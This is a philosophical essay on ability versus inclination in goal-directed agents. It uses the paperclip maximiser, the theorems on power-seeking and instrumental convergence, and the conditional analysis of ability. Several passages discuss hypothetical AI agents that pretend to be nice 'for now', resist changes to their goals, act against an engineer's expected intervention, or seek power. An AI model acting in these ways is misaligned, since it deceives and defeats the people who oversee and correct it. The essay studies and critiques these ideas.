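# Can an agent optimising X still achieve not-X? Ability and inclination in goal-directed systems

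## What it means for an agent to achieve what it does not want

Ability is what an agent can bring about, and inclination is what it tends to bring about when it has the choice. The two usually match in people, because people practise what they care about and seldom collect tools they have no use for. They can differ greatly in an agent with a single overriding aim, which may gather money, knowledge and equipment that could bring about many outcomes, even though it aims for only one of them.

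The standard example of an agent with a single goal is an imaginary machine described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). It is far cleverer than any human in almost every field, its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it resists every attempt to change that goal. The same puzzle arises for a smaller machine that has a warehouse full of steel wire, tools that cut and bend wire, and a planner, a program that works out which sequence of actions will yield the most paperclips. The puzzle is whether this machine can make staples even though it places no value on them.

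Whether a machine can make staples when it does not aim to make them depends on what "can" means. One could say yes, because a staple is a short wire with two bends, and the machine has the wire and the tools to bend it. One could also say no, because the machine does nothing for the sake of staples and might run for a thousand years without making one. Both answers describe the machine correctly, but they differ over whether an agent's lack of interest in an outcome counts against its ability to produce it.

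### The agent and its goal

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions for the outcomes it expects them to produce. It needs a goal, a model of its surroundings, a way to act on them, and a way to work out which action serves the goal.

Optimising has a stricter meaning. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), gives the usual formula:

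$$\pi^{*} = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \pi\,]$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies open to the agent, where a policy is a complete plan of action. $U$ is the agent's score for an outcome, in this case the number of paperclips, and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$ is the score the agent expects if it follows policy $\pi$. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected score. The formula doesn't include staples, so a policy that produces ten thousand of them gains or loses score only through their effect on the number of paperclips.

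This is an idealisation, since no actual system considers every policy it could follow. It also assumes that the agent has the same goal in every context. A participant in the online dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism* distinguishes two kinds of system that people call goal-directed. One kind works capably towards a fixed goal in every context. The other can also work capably towards goals, but which goal it adopts, if any, may depend on the context. The paperclip machine has a fixed goal by stipulation, but a trained AI system may not have one. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" to mean a learned pattern inside a system that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some X. Such a pattern can be as slight as a tendency to close every open bracket in code. In a system with motivations like these, the pattern that favours X may be only one of several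 influences on what the system does.

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental resource is anything useful for reaching many different final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) includes time, space, matter and free energy among these resources, arguing that a mature technology could turn them to almost any purpose. Wire is a simpler example, since the same coil can make clips or staples. Bostrom also defines "intelligence" as general skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, without specifying what the reasoning is for.

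Researchers who test AI systems call ability "capability" and inclination "propensity". Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally define capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. An observer who saw only a system's scores might mistake the effect of its propensities for a lack of capability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, imagine a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. The bias leads it to make bad assignments, although it can find the best ones whenever age and gender play no part. They also point out that a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate people is less likely to succeed at persuasion.

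### Three readings of "not-X"

If an agent works towards outcome X, "not-X" could mean the absence of X, the opposite of X, or something to which the agent is indifferent. The paperclip machine is better able to produce some of these than others.

Absence is the easiest form of not-X to achieve. A maximiser's goal has no natural zero point, so any world with fewer paperclips than the machine could have made falls short of X. The machine can cause a shortfall by standing idle, which requires no skill or steel. Idleness is also among the things it is least inclined to do, so ability and inclination differ here about as much as they can.

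The opposite of X would be a world in which the agent has found and melted the existing paperclips and wrecked the factories that could replace them. This takes effort and a good deal of knowledge. An agent that wants paperclips already has much of that knowledge, because it has reason to learn where they are and what destroys them. Replacing $U$ with $-U$ doesn't change the facts about paperclips, but the agent would still have to find plans that it had never had any reason to look for.

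The answer varies most for outcomes to which the agent is indifferent. Staples are similar to paperclips, so a machine that makes paperclips can probably make staples too. The machine is also indifferent to sonnets and malaria vaccines, but learning to bend wire may have taught it nothing about producing either. The staple example therefore favours the answer yes, and it would be rash to generalise from it to every outcome outside the agent's goal.

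An agent that is indifferent to an outcome can still oppose it. A machine that maximises paperclips places no value, positive or negative, on staples. But steel used for staples can't be used for paperclips, so as long as steel is scarce, the machine will oppose using it for staples as firmly as if its goal were to prevent them.

### Four routes to not-X

An agent that optimises X may produce not-X in four ways: by mistake, as a side effect, as a means to more X later, or because its goal has changed. The agent's values change only in the last case.

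The simplest case is a mistake, as when a machine meant to make paperclips misreads a drawing and makes a crate of staples, believing they are clips. A badly chosen proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what one really wants, can also lead to one. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an AI system that increases the number of smiles in the world as a proxy for human happiness, and does so by reshaping people's faces or filling the galaxy with tiny smiling ones. Whether the system has made a mistake depends on whether smiles are its final goal. If it values happiness and counts smiles because it believes that smiles go with happiness, it is wrong about how to achieve X. If its builders gave it smiles as a final goal, it has achieved its own X without any mistake, and the result is a failure only by the builders' measure.

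The machine can cause side effects without making a mistake. Its furnaces warm the river beside the factory and the fish die. The machine may have foreseen this, but dead fish make no difference to the number of clips. Arbital describes this indifference: "A paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, it just wants paperclips." In Bostrom's original story, the side effect is the loss of the earth, which the machine converts into paperclip factories before it moves on to space.

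Not-X can also be a means to X, as when the machine makes staples, sells them, and buys more wire with the proceeds. Agents do this constantly. People buy plane tickets without any love of buying them, to take Arbital's example, and a chess program that normally protects its pawns will sacrifice one when that offers the best chance of checkmate. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* similarly argues that if aliens credibly offered human beings a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people who care nothing for paperclips would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many.

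Conduct of this kind can last a long time and look convincing. The same entry lists pretending to be nice "for now" as one strategy open to a paperclip maximiser. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi, in a setting where the best way to get more digits happens to be to promote human welfare. The agent would do so until it was in a situation where harming people would yield more digits.

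As that example shows, an agent can pursue not-X as a means only while it expects to end up with more X as a result. The paperclip machine will stop production for a month to build a bigger line, which is an absence of X, and it will melt a batch of bent clips to recover the wire, which is the opposite of X on a small scale. It will not permanently convert the whole factory to making staples.

An agent optimising X can achieve not-X by mistake, as a side effect or as a means to X, and any busy agent routinely does so. People who ask the question usually have a different case in mind, in which the agent achieves not-X on purpose and at the lasting expense of X. For that, the agent needs a different goal. If an engineer edits the machine's program so that $U$ counts staples, for example, the machine makes staples.

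An agent with a clear final goal will not normally change that goal. Bostrom explains that an agent whose top goal is X has no reason to make itself want Y instead if it expects the change to make X less likely. Arbital gives the example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees the killings and judges the pill by his current values.

Bostrom lists several exceptions in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent might make keeping promises a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Other agents may have preferences about its goals, and it may benefit from satisfying them. The agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. It might drop part of its goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to justify. People similarly change their own goals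 when they decide to have a child whom they do not yet value but expect to love. In the case of promises, the agent adopts the new goal as a means to its old one.

Bostrom limits the argument to agents with an identifiable top goal, and says that human beings may not have one.

The dispute is about this route. After the engineer's edit, the machine makes staples, but by then it wants staples. Some may argue that it could make staples all along, since the wire, tools and planner are unchanged and only a line of code is different. Others may reply that the agent in question was the one that wanted clips, and that agent never made staples.

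### Senses of "able"

Part of this disagreement is about words, and the most useful philosophical distinction for working out how much is between general and specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains it with two tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. The other has the same training but is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve, because she has the competence, but she lacks the means and the occasion to do it now. A paperclip machine with an empty warehouse likewise has the general ability to make paperclips but not the specific ability.

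Which of the two a speaker means often depends on why the subject came up. For example, Jane knows how to ride a bike, but a thief has taken hers. On a view that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whether "Jane can ride her bike" is true depends on whether the conversation is about what she can do in general or what she can do as things stand.

The same entry separates simple from intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in the simple sense, because she did it. But she had no control over the result, and intentional ability requires some control, though philosophers disagree about how much. The machine that misread its drawing was able to make staples only in the simple sense. The machine that sells staples to buy wire makes them deliberately and can do it again, so if something prevents it from making them at a loss, the obstacle is not a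 lack of skill.

Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what the system does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with an exam that one student fails out of anxiety despite knowing the material, and another passes by cheating despite knowing nothing. A result alone therefore does not prove whether competence is present or missing. The same paper says that researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to discount successes and hardly ever to excuse failures. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires, but still shows the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative answers. The absence of staples in a warehouse is likewise a fact about performance.

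None of this settles how to treat a missing goal. The tennis player lacks a racquet, the anxious student lacks calm, and the paperclip machine lacks any desire for staples. A racquet is outside the player, so there is reason not to treat the desire like the racquet, as just one more thing needed to exercise a general ability. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin calls an ability "narrow" if an agent has it in virtue of its internal make-up alone, so that two exact duplicates always share it. An agent's goal is part of that make-up, unlike its stock of wire.

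People who disagree at this point may still agree about every staple the machine will in fact ever make. They hold one or more of four positions:

- Resources and planning serve any goal, so a machine that can plan for paperclips already has what it takes to make staples, and only its aim would have to change.
- Ability means success if the agent tried, a theory that philosophers call the conditional analysis, so the machine can make staples as long as it would make them if it tried, whether or not it ever does try.
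- An agent that cannot bring itself to want, choose or try for an outcome cannot bring that outcome about, so a machine with no way of coming to want staples for their own sake is unable to make them for their own sake, however much wire it owns.
- Skills are tied to the goals under which the agent learned them, so a machine that learned everything it knows by making paperclips may lose some of its skill when somebody gives it a different goal.

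## The case that resources and planning serve any goal

People who say the paperclip machine can make staples usually think of its goal as only the standard its planner uses to rank plans. If they are right, a machine that ranked plans by how many staples they would produce could use the same planner and the same warehouse, and the fact that the present machine doesn't aim to make staples is no evidence that it can't.

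### Separate goals, shared means

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states the general principle that almost any level of intelligence could, in theory, be combined with almost any final goal. So if the paperclip machine is possible, an equally clever staple maximiser is too.

Bostrom rejects the common objection that a clever enough agent would see that paperclips are not worth wanting. He cites David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. His argument would also work without Hume's view, as long as an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs incline it to do. He also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the usual way unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday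 over a mild ache on Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

There are a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. It implies that there could be a clever staple maximiser, but not that anyone could turn this paperclip machine into one, or that the machine would be equally clever afterwards. Bostrom warns against reading it as a claim that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. To answer yes, we must also claim that a single agent's resources and planner would serve a new goal about as well as they serve the old one.

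Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis supports the claim about resources. He argues that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming better at thinking, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both want metal, electricity, better factories and a good understanding of metallurgy, so an inspector might not be able to tell their warehouses apart until they started production.

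Even a modest goal can lead an agent to acquire a lot of resources. In another of Bostrom's examples, an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking as long as no other use of the resources served its goal better.

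### Targets the planner does not value

Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* makes the matching argument about planners. It responds to the view that an agent that values resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than one that wants them only to make paperclips.

The reply describes what a very capable paperclip maximiser would have to do. It must control matter to make paperclips, explore space to get matter, and build probes to explore space. Building probes requires bringing materials together in one place, which means laying rails for a cart of titanium, which at some point means moving a controller upward. The agent values none of these things for its own sake, but it must pursue each one competently and without undermining later steps. An agent that could not do this could not build a factory, or even cross a room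 without tangling its limbs.

If the goal at the top of the chain changes, so that the agent wants to hoard resources instead of turning them into clips, almost everything below it stays the same. Most of the agent's thinking goes into how to build a probe, and very little into checking that the probe serves the final goal. While laying rails, the agent can largely ignore what the titanium is for. Arbital allows that some goals might need more checking than others, and supposes for the sake of argument that this adds 5 per cent to the computation required, which a competent agent could still carry out.

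This is a good argument against the idea that skill requires love of the task. But the agent pursues each subgoal in the chain only in ways that serve its final goal. For example, it aims to control matter in a way that leaves the matter available for paperclips. It will therefore reject any plan to make staples that would leave it with fewer paperclips, unless somebody changes its final goal.

The argument also works best when the two goals share most of their steps. Arbital describes adding one more "straightforward" target. Hoarding titanium and making clips from titanium share every step but the last, whereas making a malaria vaccine shares only the early ones, such as getting money, electricity and laboratory space. The machine would have to plan the rest from scratch. A general planner can do that, but the argument relies on most of the planning already being done.

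### A measure of how many goals a position serves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalise the idea of an all-purpose position in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves step by step between a finite number of states, and where it goes next depends only on its present state and its action. A function $R$ assigns a reward to each state and represents a goal. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The optimal value $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent can collect starting from state $s$.

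Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, is an average of this optimal value over many goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over goals. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. Later rewards have weights $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$, $\gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

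Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of $n$ outcomes and then stay there, and that the reward for each outcome is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A perfect player goes to the outcome with the highest reward, so POWER is the expected value of the highest of $n$ draws:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R_1,\dots,R_n)\big]=\int_0^1 (1-x^{n})\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This value is 1/2 with one reachable outcome, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three. Turner and colleagues give the value 1/2 for a terminal state, such as being switched off, where the agent can only stay put.

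POWER does not depend on the agent's actual goal. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser in the same position have the same POWER, because it measures what a perfect player could do from there under goals drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. This is close to what the yes side means by ability. Turner and colleagues also prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to move towards states that keep more options open. So an agent that optimises some unknown X will often pass through positions from which it could reach many other outcomes.

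### Procedures that somebody can point elsewhere

No real agent always acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality and ask only how a decision procedure's output changes when someone changes its settings.

Their introductory case is the video game Pac-Man, cut down to three possible endings. The player dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. A utility function gives each ending a number, and the procedure picks the ending with the highest. There are six ways to hand out the numbers 10, 5 and 0:

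| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Ending chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

The player dies under two settings. In either one, swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's or the apple's gives a setting under which the player eats fruit and survives. The two fatal settings therefore lead to four different settings in which the player eats fruit. Because there are two kinds of fruit and only one ghost, the player eats fruit under at least twice as many settings as it dies under.

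The general theorem has the same structure. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is retargetable from A to B by $n$ permutations if, for every setting that favours A, there are $n$ ways of rearranging the setting so that it favours B. The procedure must accept the rearranged settings, and no two of the rearrangements may ever produce the same setting. It follows by counting that at least $n$ times as many rearrangements of any setting favour B as favour A. The proof does not require the procedure to be optimal, or even sensible. The theorem does not cover a procedure that always picks the ghost, because changing the setting never changes its choice.

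However, the definition of "retargetable" is weaker than the name suggests. Turner and Tadepalli count a procedure that picks an ending at random as retargetable from ghost to fruit because it favours fruit under every setting, even though nobody could steer it to anything. A procedure may also be retargetable towards a large set of outcomes without being retargetable towards each outcome in it. The theorem covers what most settings produce, but whether the paperclip machine can make staples depends on whether one particular setting produces them.

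The paper's longer example, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, comes closer to that question. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords and other items. Suppose a learning algorithm can explore three rooms beyond the starting room and find a sword there, and the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. If the key in the starting room is worth more than the sword, the algorithm may train a player that stays there. When the experimenter swaps the two values, it trains a player that fetches the sword. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room under any reward of this kind, so changing the reward cannot make it fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms often impress people because changing the reward can direct the algorithms toward different outcomes.

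In this example, the experimenter redirects the training procedure. Changing the reward and training again produces a second player, and the first may be no better at fetching swords than it was before. The example supports a yes answer for a planner that takes its goal as an input, since such a planner can start on the new goal at once. It doesn't settle the question for a trained network, and only experiments that redirect the network itself can show how much of its skill it keeps.

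### Ten units of metal

The argument so far has assumed that resources stay general. But an agent pursuing X keeps turning general resources into specific ones, and we can use simple arithmetic to show how this affects its ability to produce anything else.

Suppose the paperclip machine has 10 units of metal and simple tools that make one clip or one staple from each unit. It can make 10 clips, 10 staples, or a mixture that adds up to 10. It can also trade 3 units of metal for a clip-only die, a shaped stamp that makes 3 clips from each unit. The remaining 7 units are enough for 21 clips or, with its simple tools, 7 staples. It could instead have traded the same 3 units for a general machine that makes 3 clips or 3 staples from each unit.

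| Position | Most clips it can still make | Most staples it can still make |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units and simple tools | 10 | 10 |
| After buying the clip-only die | 21 | 7 |
| After buying the general machine | 21 | 21 |
| After using up the metal | 0 | 0 |

Metal and the general machine serve either goal, but the die is useful only for making clips, and buying it means the agent can make 3 fewer staples. The agent's ability to make staples also changes over time. It can make ten before it buys the die but not afterwards, and once it has finished its clips, it can't make any unless it can melt them down.

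If the die and the general machine require the same amount of metal, a paperclip maximiser has no preference between them, since it can make 21 clips either way. If the general machine requires 4 units instead of 3, it leaves enough metal for only 18 clips, so the maximiser chooses the die. It would do so however little extra metal the general machine required. An agent that cares only about X keeps its ability to produce not-X when that ability requires no extra resources or is useful for X, and otherwise gives it up for the smallest gain in X.

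Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares reached a similar result on a larger scale in 2015. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) sets out their model in detail. The model divides a universe into regions and gives an agent preferences about the state of some of them. If the agent is indifferent to a region and can use its resources to gain more elsewhere, its best strategy is to take those resources. In the simplest example, each region is a row of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a good bit in one region and can use that unit to repair a bit in another, so it scrambles the bits in every region it does not care about. Nobody can then use those bits for anything else.

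### Reasons to keep options and reasons to destroy them

An agent that optimises X usually has some reason to keep its means general, because it does not know exactly what X will require. A clip maker, for example, may find that clip prices fall or that a customer offers wire in exchange for staples. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a simple version of this. He describes a position by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) open to the agent there. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent that maximises its expected score can never do worse by choosing the first, whatever its goal. The same holds for free information, since the agent can ignore what it learns, and for survival, on the slightly idealised assumption that a living agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

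Tarsney makes the standard assumption that the agent is certain its goal will not change. Without that assumption, extra options can be a liability. Suppose the clip-only die will arrive tomorrow, and the machine assigns probability $p$ to an engineer switching its goal to staples overnight. If the machine waits, it can expect $21(1-p)$ clips. If it uses its simple tools today, it gets 10 for certain. Judged by its present goal, it should use up the metal today whenever $p$ is greater than 11/21, or about 52 per cent. It would then have removed its own ability to make staples, despite being indifferent to them, because its successor might not make clips.

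The incentive is stronger when not-X is the opposite of X. A successor that made staples would merely waste metal, but one that wanted as few paperclips as possible would also use the present machine's records to find existing clips and its furnace to destroy them. If the machine expects such a change and can't prevent it, it has reason to delete the records and scrap the furnace, unless it needs them too much itself. The same reasoning applies to helpers. According to Arbital, an agent optimising one goal will not build a subordinate that generally optimises a different one, even if that subordinate would take fewer resources to run, because the subordinate might never give back what it collects.

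Bostrom lists other reasons for an agent to forgo a capability. Developing it may take more resources than it is worth, or the agent may have promised not to develop it. A world government unsure of its own stability might avoid inventing things that would help rebels, even if those inventions also had good uses. Agents also discard abilities they no longer need. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

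For this reason, an agent's ability to produce not-X can depend on what it expects other people to do. Two machines with the same goal and the same planner might differ completely in what they could still produce, because only one of them expected the engineer to intervene.

### What an average leaves out

POWER averages over many goals, so a high score also does not show that an agent can reach a particular outcome, such as the not-X in question. Suppose an agent can reach three of four possible outcomes. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER is 3/4, compared with 4/5 if it could reach all four. Being completely unable to reach the fourth outcome therefore lowers its POWER by only 0.05. With a hundred outcomes, being unable to reach one lowers it by about 0.0001.

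The same is true in the metal example. Averaged over the two goals, the machine can make 10 items before it buys the die and 14 afterwards (halfway between 21 and 7). The average rises even though the machine can make fewer staples.

Choosing a different distribution avoids the problem. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is so sensitive to this choice that a distribution concentrated on rewarding shutdown gives the shutdown state the highest POWER. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all its weight on staples, POWER measures how well a perfect player could do at staples. This is the right quantity for the question, but it no longer averages over goals, so it doesn't support the idea that means which serve most goals will serve this one.

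POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it in their main text, assumes optimal play. It therefore measures what the environment permits, which may be far more than the agent's own procedure could find. The later rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* count in full towards the POWER of the starting position because a perfect player could reach them, but DQN starts in that position and never reaches them. An appendix to their paper relaxes the assumption of optimal play.

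The count of outcomes also depends on how the world is divided up. If clips and staples are two outcomes, POWER is 2/3. If staples come in ten shades of grey, and each shade gets an independent reward, there are eleven outcomes and POWER is 11/12, although nothing about the factory has changed. Thorstad uses this dependence to object to the theorems in a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single state of being shut down with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which an agent can never leave once it has entered. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. A defender might answer that a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but accepting it means no longer drawing conclusions from the number of states alone. If a defender instead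 accepts that most reward functions favour Dreamland, it follows that adding such a network is an easy way to make these agents harmless.

Tarsney's comparison of whole sets of lotteries avoids averaging and handles the metal example well. The general machine allows everything the simple tools allowed and more, so buying it is a pure gain in power. The clip-only die allows more clips but fewer staples, so neither position includes the other and the definition does not rank them. Tarsney also considers a looser definition that lets one relabel the outcomes before comparing. This would rank the die higher, because the machine can end up with any of 92 combinations of clips and staples with it, but only 66 without it. But relabelling discards information about which combinations the machine has lost, and that information matters here.

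He then proves that no measure of power can rank all positions and still predict which one an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent may rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In another, it may raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is content with two of the outcomes and dreads the third prefers the first position, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives only a 4/5 chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second position, because a chance of 3/5 is better than 1/2. Which position gives more power therefore depends on the goal, and a claim that an agent is "able to do almost anything" has to be checked against the particular thing in question.

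### Useful to have and worth pursuing

The best-known criticisms of instrumental convergence are about whether agents would pursue resources and power, rather than whether these would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would improve an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument that AI systems endanger humanity needs a still stronger claim, that they would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad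 argues that nobody has established this claim.

J. Dmitri Gallow makes almost the same distinction in a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?*. He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take time and probably fail. He then supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are chosen at random and works out which choices it would tend to make. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires, and having more choices later, but none towards survival or acquiring resources as such.

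Goal Realization is about ability and Goal Pursuit is about inclination. Answering yes requires only that Goal Realization hold for whatever the agent already has. If a warehouse of steel would help with making staples, it would help the paperclip machine make them, whether or not most agents would bother to fill a warehouse. Thorstad's complaint that the theorems ignore the people who design AI systems also concerns inclination. He observes that most rearrangements of the true moral values would count against helping an old lady across the road, but that this is no reason to expect a decent agent to mug her. That is a fair point about what the agent will do, but it doesn't make the agent any less able to mug her.

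The criticisms do matter for how many resources an agent will acquire. Gallow describes a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Collecting factories or energy would only delay the delivery, so a capable optimiser need not have many all-purpose resources. This agent may plan very well, but if someone redirected it to making staples, it would first have to find metal.

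Alexander Turner, who led the work on POWER, has also become critical of it. In May 2023 he added a note to his earlier post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. Training with a reward changes a network's behaviour, but the reward need not become the network's goal, so a different reward need not produce a different goal. He regards the work on retargetable procedures as more realistic in this respect.

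Tarsney offers a partial defence against Gallow's objection that if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends without any sacrifice, it is trivially useful, as free birthday candles are. He answers that his results, though elementary, have consequences, because an agent that gains from having more options will accept some sacrifice or risk to get them. He concedes that the results may predict little about agents in a crowded world where every choice rules out other options. They predict more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would give an agent reason to want that power, unless getting it required a very large sacrifice or the agent's prospects were already good. An agent with that power could also bring about nearly every not-X.

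Tarsney gives an everyday example of power in this sense: a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that the rest would agree if any one of them suggested something else. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings, and could get anchovies, which none of them wants, just by asking.

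## The case that ability means success if the agent tried

The claim that friends ordering a pizza can get anchovies means only that they would get them if one of them asked, so it can be true even though none of them will ask. Many philosophers have treated all claims about ability this way. On their theory, the conditional analysis, what an agent wants affects only whether it tries.

### From Hume to trying

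David Hume gave an early version in 1748, in a discussion of free will. He defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will", and thought that everyone has it who isn't a prisoner in chains. In 1912 G. E. Moore made the idea into a definition: a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to. As Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, recounts, critics soon found problems with "chose". People do some things without choosing to, and sometimes they choose to do a thing they are able to do and still fail. Philosophers considered "want", "wish", "intend" and "will" instead, ran into counterexamples to many of these, and by the early 1960s had more or less settled on "try":

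> S is able to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

Kittle thinks "try" did better because it assumes less about how action works. A definition that uses "intend", for example, assumes that an intention accompanies every action. On the usual account, to try to open a door is to do on purpose whatever one thinks will open it if the rest of the world cooperates, so the trying is not a separate mental event.

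"Would" also needs a definition. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, use Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, which considers the possible situation most like the actual one in which S does try. If $w$ is the actual situation and $f$ picks out the closest alternative, the analysis becomes:

$$S \text{ can do } A \text{ in } w \iff S \text{ does } A \text{ in } f(S \text{ tries to do } A,\; w)$$

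On a weaker theory than the conditional analysis, an agent can do whatever its make-up and circumstances do not rule out. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Nothing rules it out, so on the weaker theory she is right. On the conditional analysis, her claim means that she would hit it if she tried, which nobody would assert with confidence. Susie can, however, say the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", because she would manage it if she tried. A small child is hardly more likely to say that than to hit a bullseye, so likelihood can't explain the difference between the two cases.

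The same idea separates ability from inclination. Let $T$ be the event that an agent tries to bring about outcome $A$. Then

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(A \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)\,P(A \mid \text{not } T)$$

$P(T)$ measures inclination and $P(A \mid T)$ measures ability. Suppose one system tries on 2 per cent of occasions and succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts, while another tries on 90 per cent and succeeds in 2 per cent. If neither ever succeeds without trying, both produce the outcome on 1.8 per cent of occasions. Counting outcomes alone would therefore not reveal that the first system has more ability and the second more inclination.

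### What follows for the paperclip machine

The paperclip machine has 10 units of metal and would make ten staples if it tried, so it can make ten. Spending metal on a die or on clips lowers that number, but the machine's indifference to staples doesn't affect it.

The machine sometimes tries to make staples, because it can trade them for wire. Suppose a swindler sends it a forged order that promises a tonne of wire for ten staples. It makes the staples, the wire never comes, and it ends up with ten fewer clips than it could have had. Its goal hasn't changed, and a false belief was enough to make it try to make staples. So we can ask what would happen if this machine tried to make staples without imagining one with different values.

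The analysis is harder to apply when the machine would be knowingly making staples at the lasting expense of clips. It would try to do that only if its goal were different, which returns us to the dispute over whether it would still be the same machine.

The analysis also leaves open how long the agent may try. If the machine tried to make a malaria vaccine this afternoon, it would fail, but if it tried for thirty years, with a general planner and the income from a clip factory, it might learn enough biology to succeed. Both statements can be true of the same machine, so "it can make a vaccine" is incomplete unless it specifies the time and materials available.

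### The missed putt

A good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses, so it is false that she would have sunk it if she tried. In Stalnaker's terms, the closest situation in which she tries is the actual one, since nothing resembles the actual situation more than itself. The conditional analysis therefore implies that she was unable to make the putt, but most people would say that she was able to and missed.

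According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender might reply that the analysis covers only specific ability. On this view, the golfer lacked the specific ability to sink this putt but kept the general ability to sink putts like it. This reply fits poorly with the usual distinction between the two, on which a tennis player at the service line has the specific ability to serve even if her ball hits the net.

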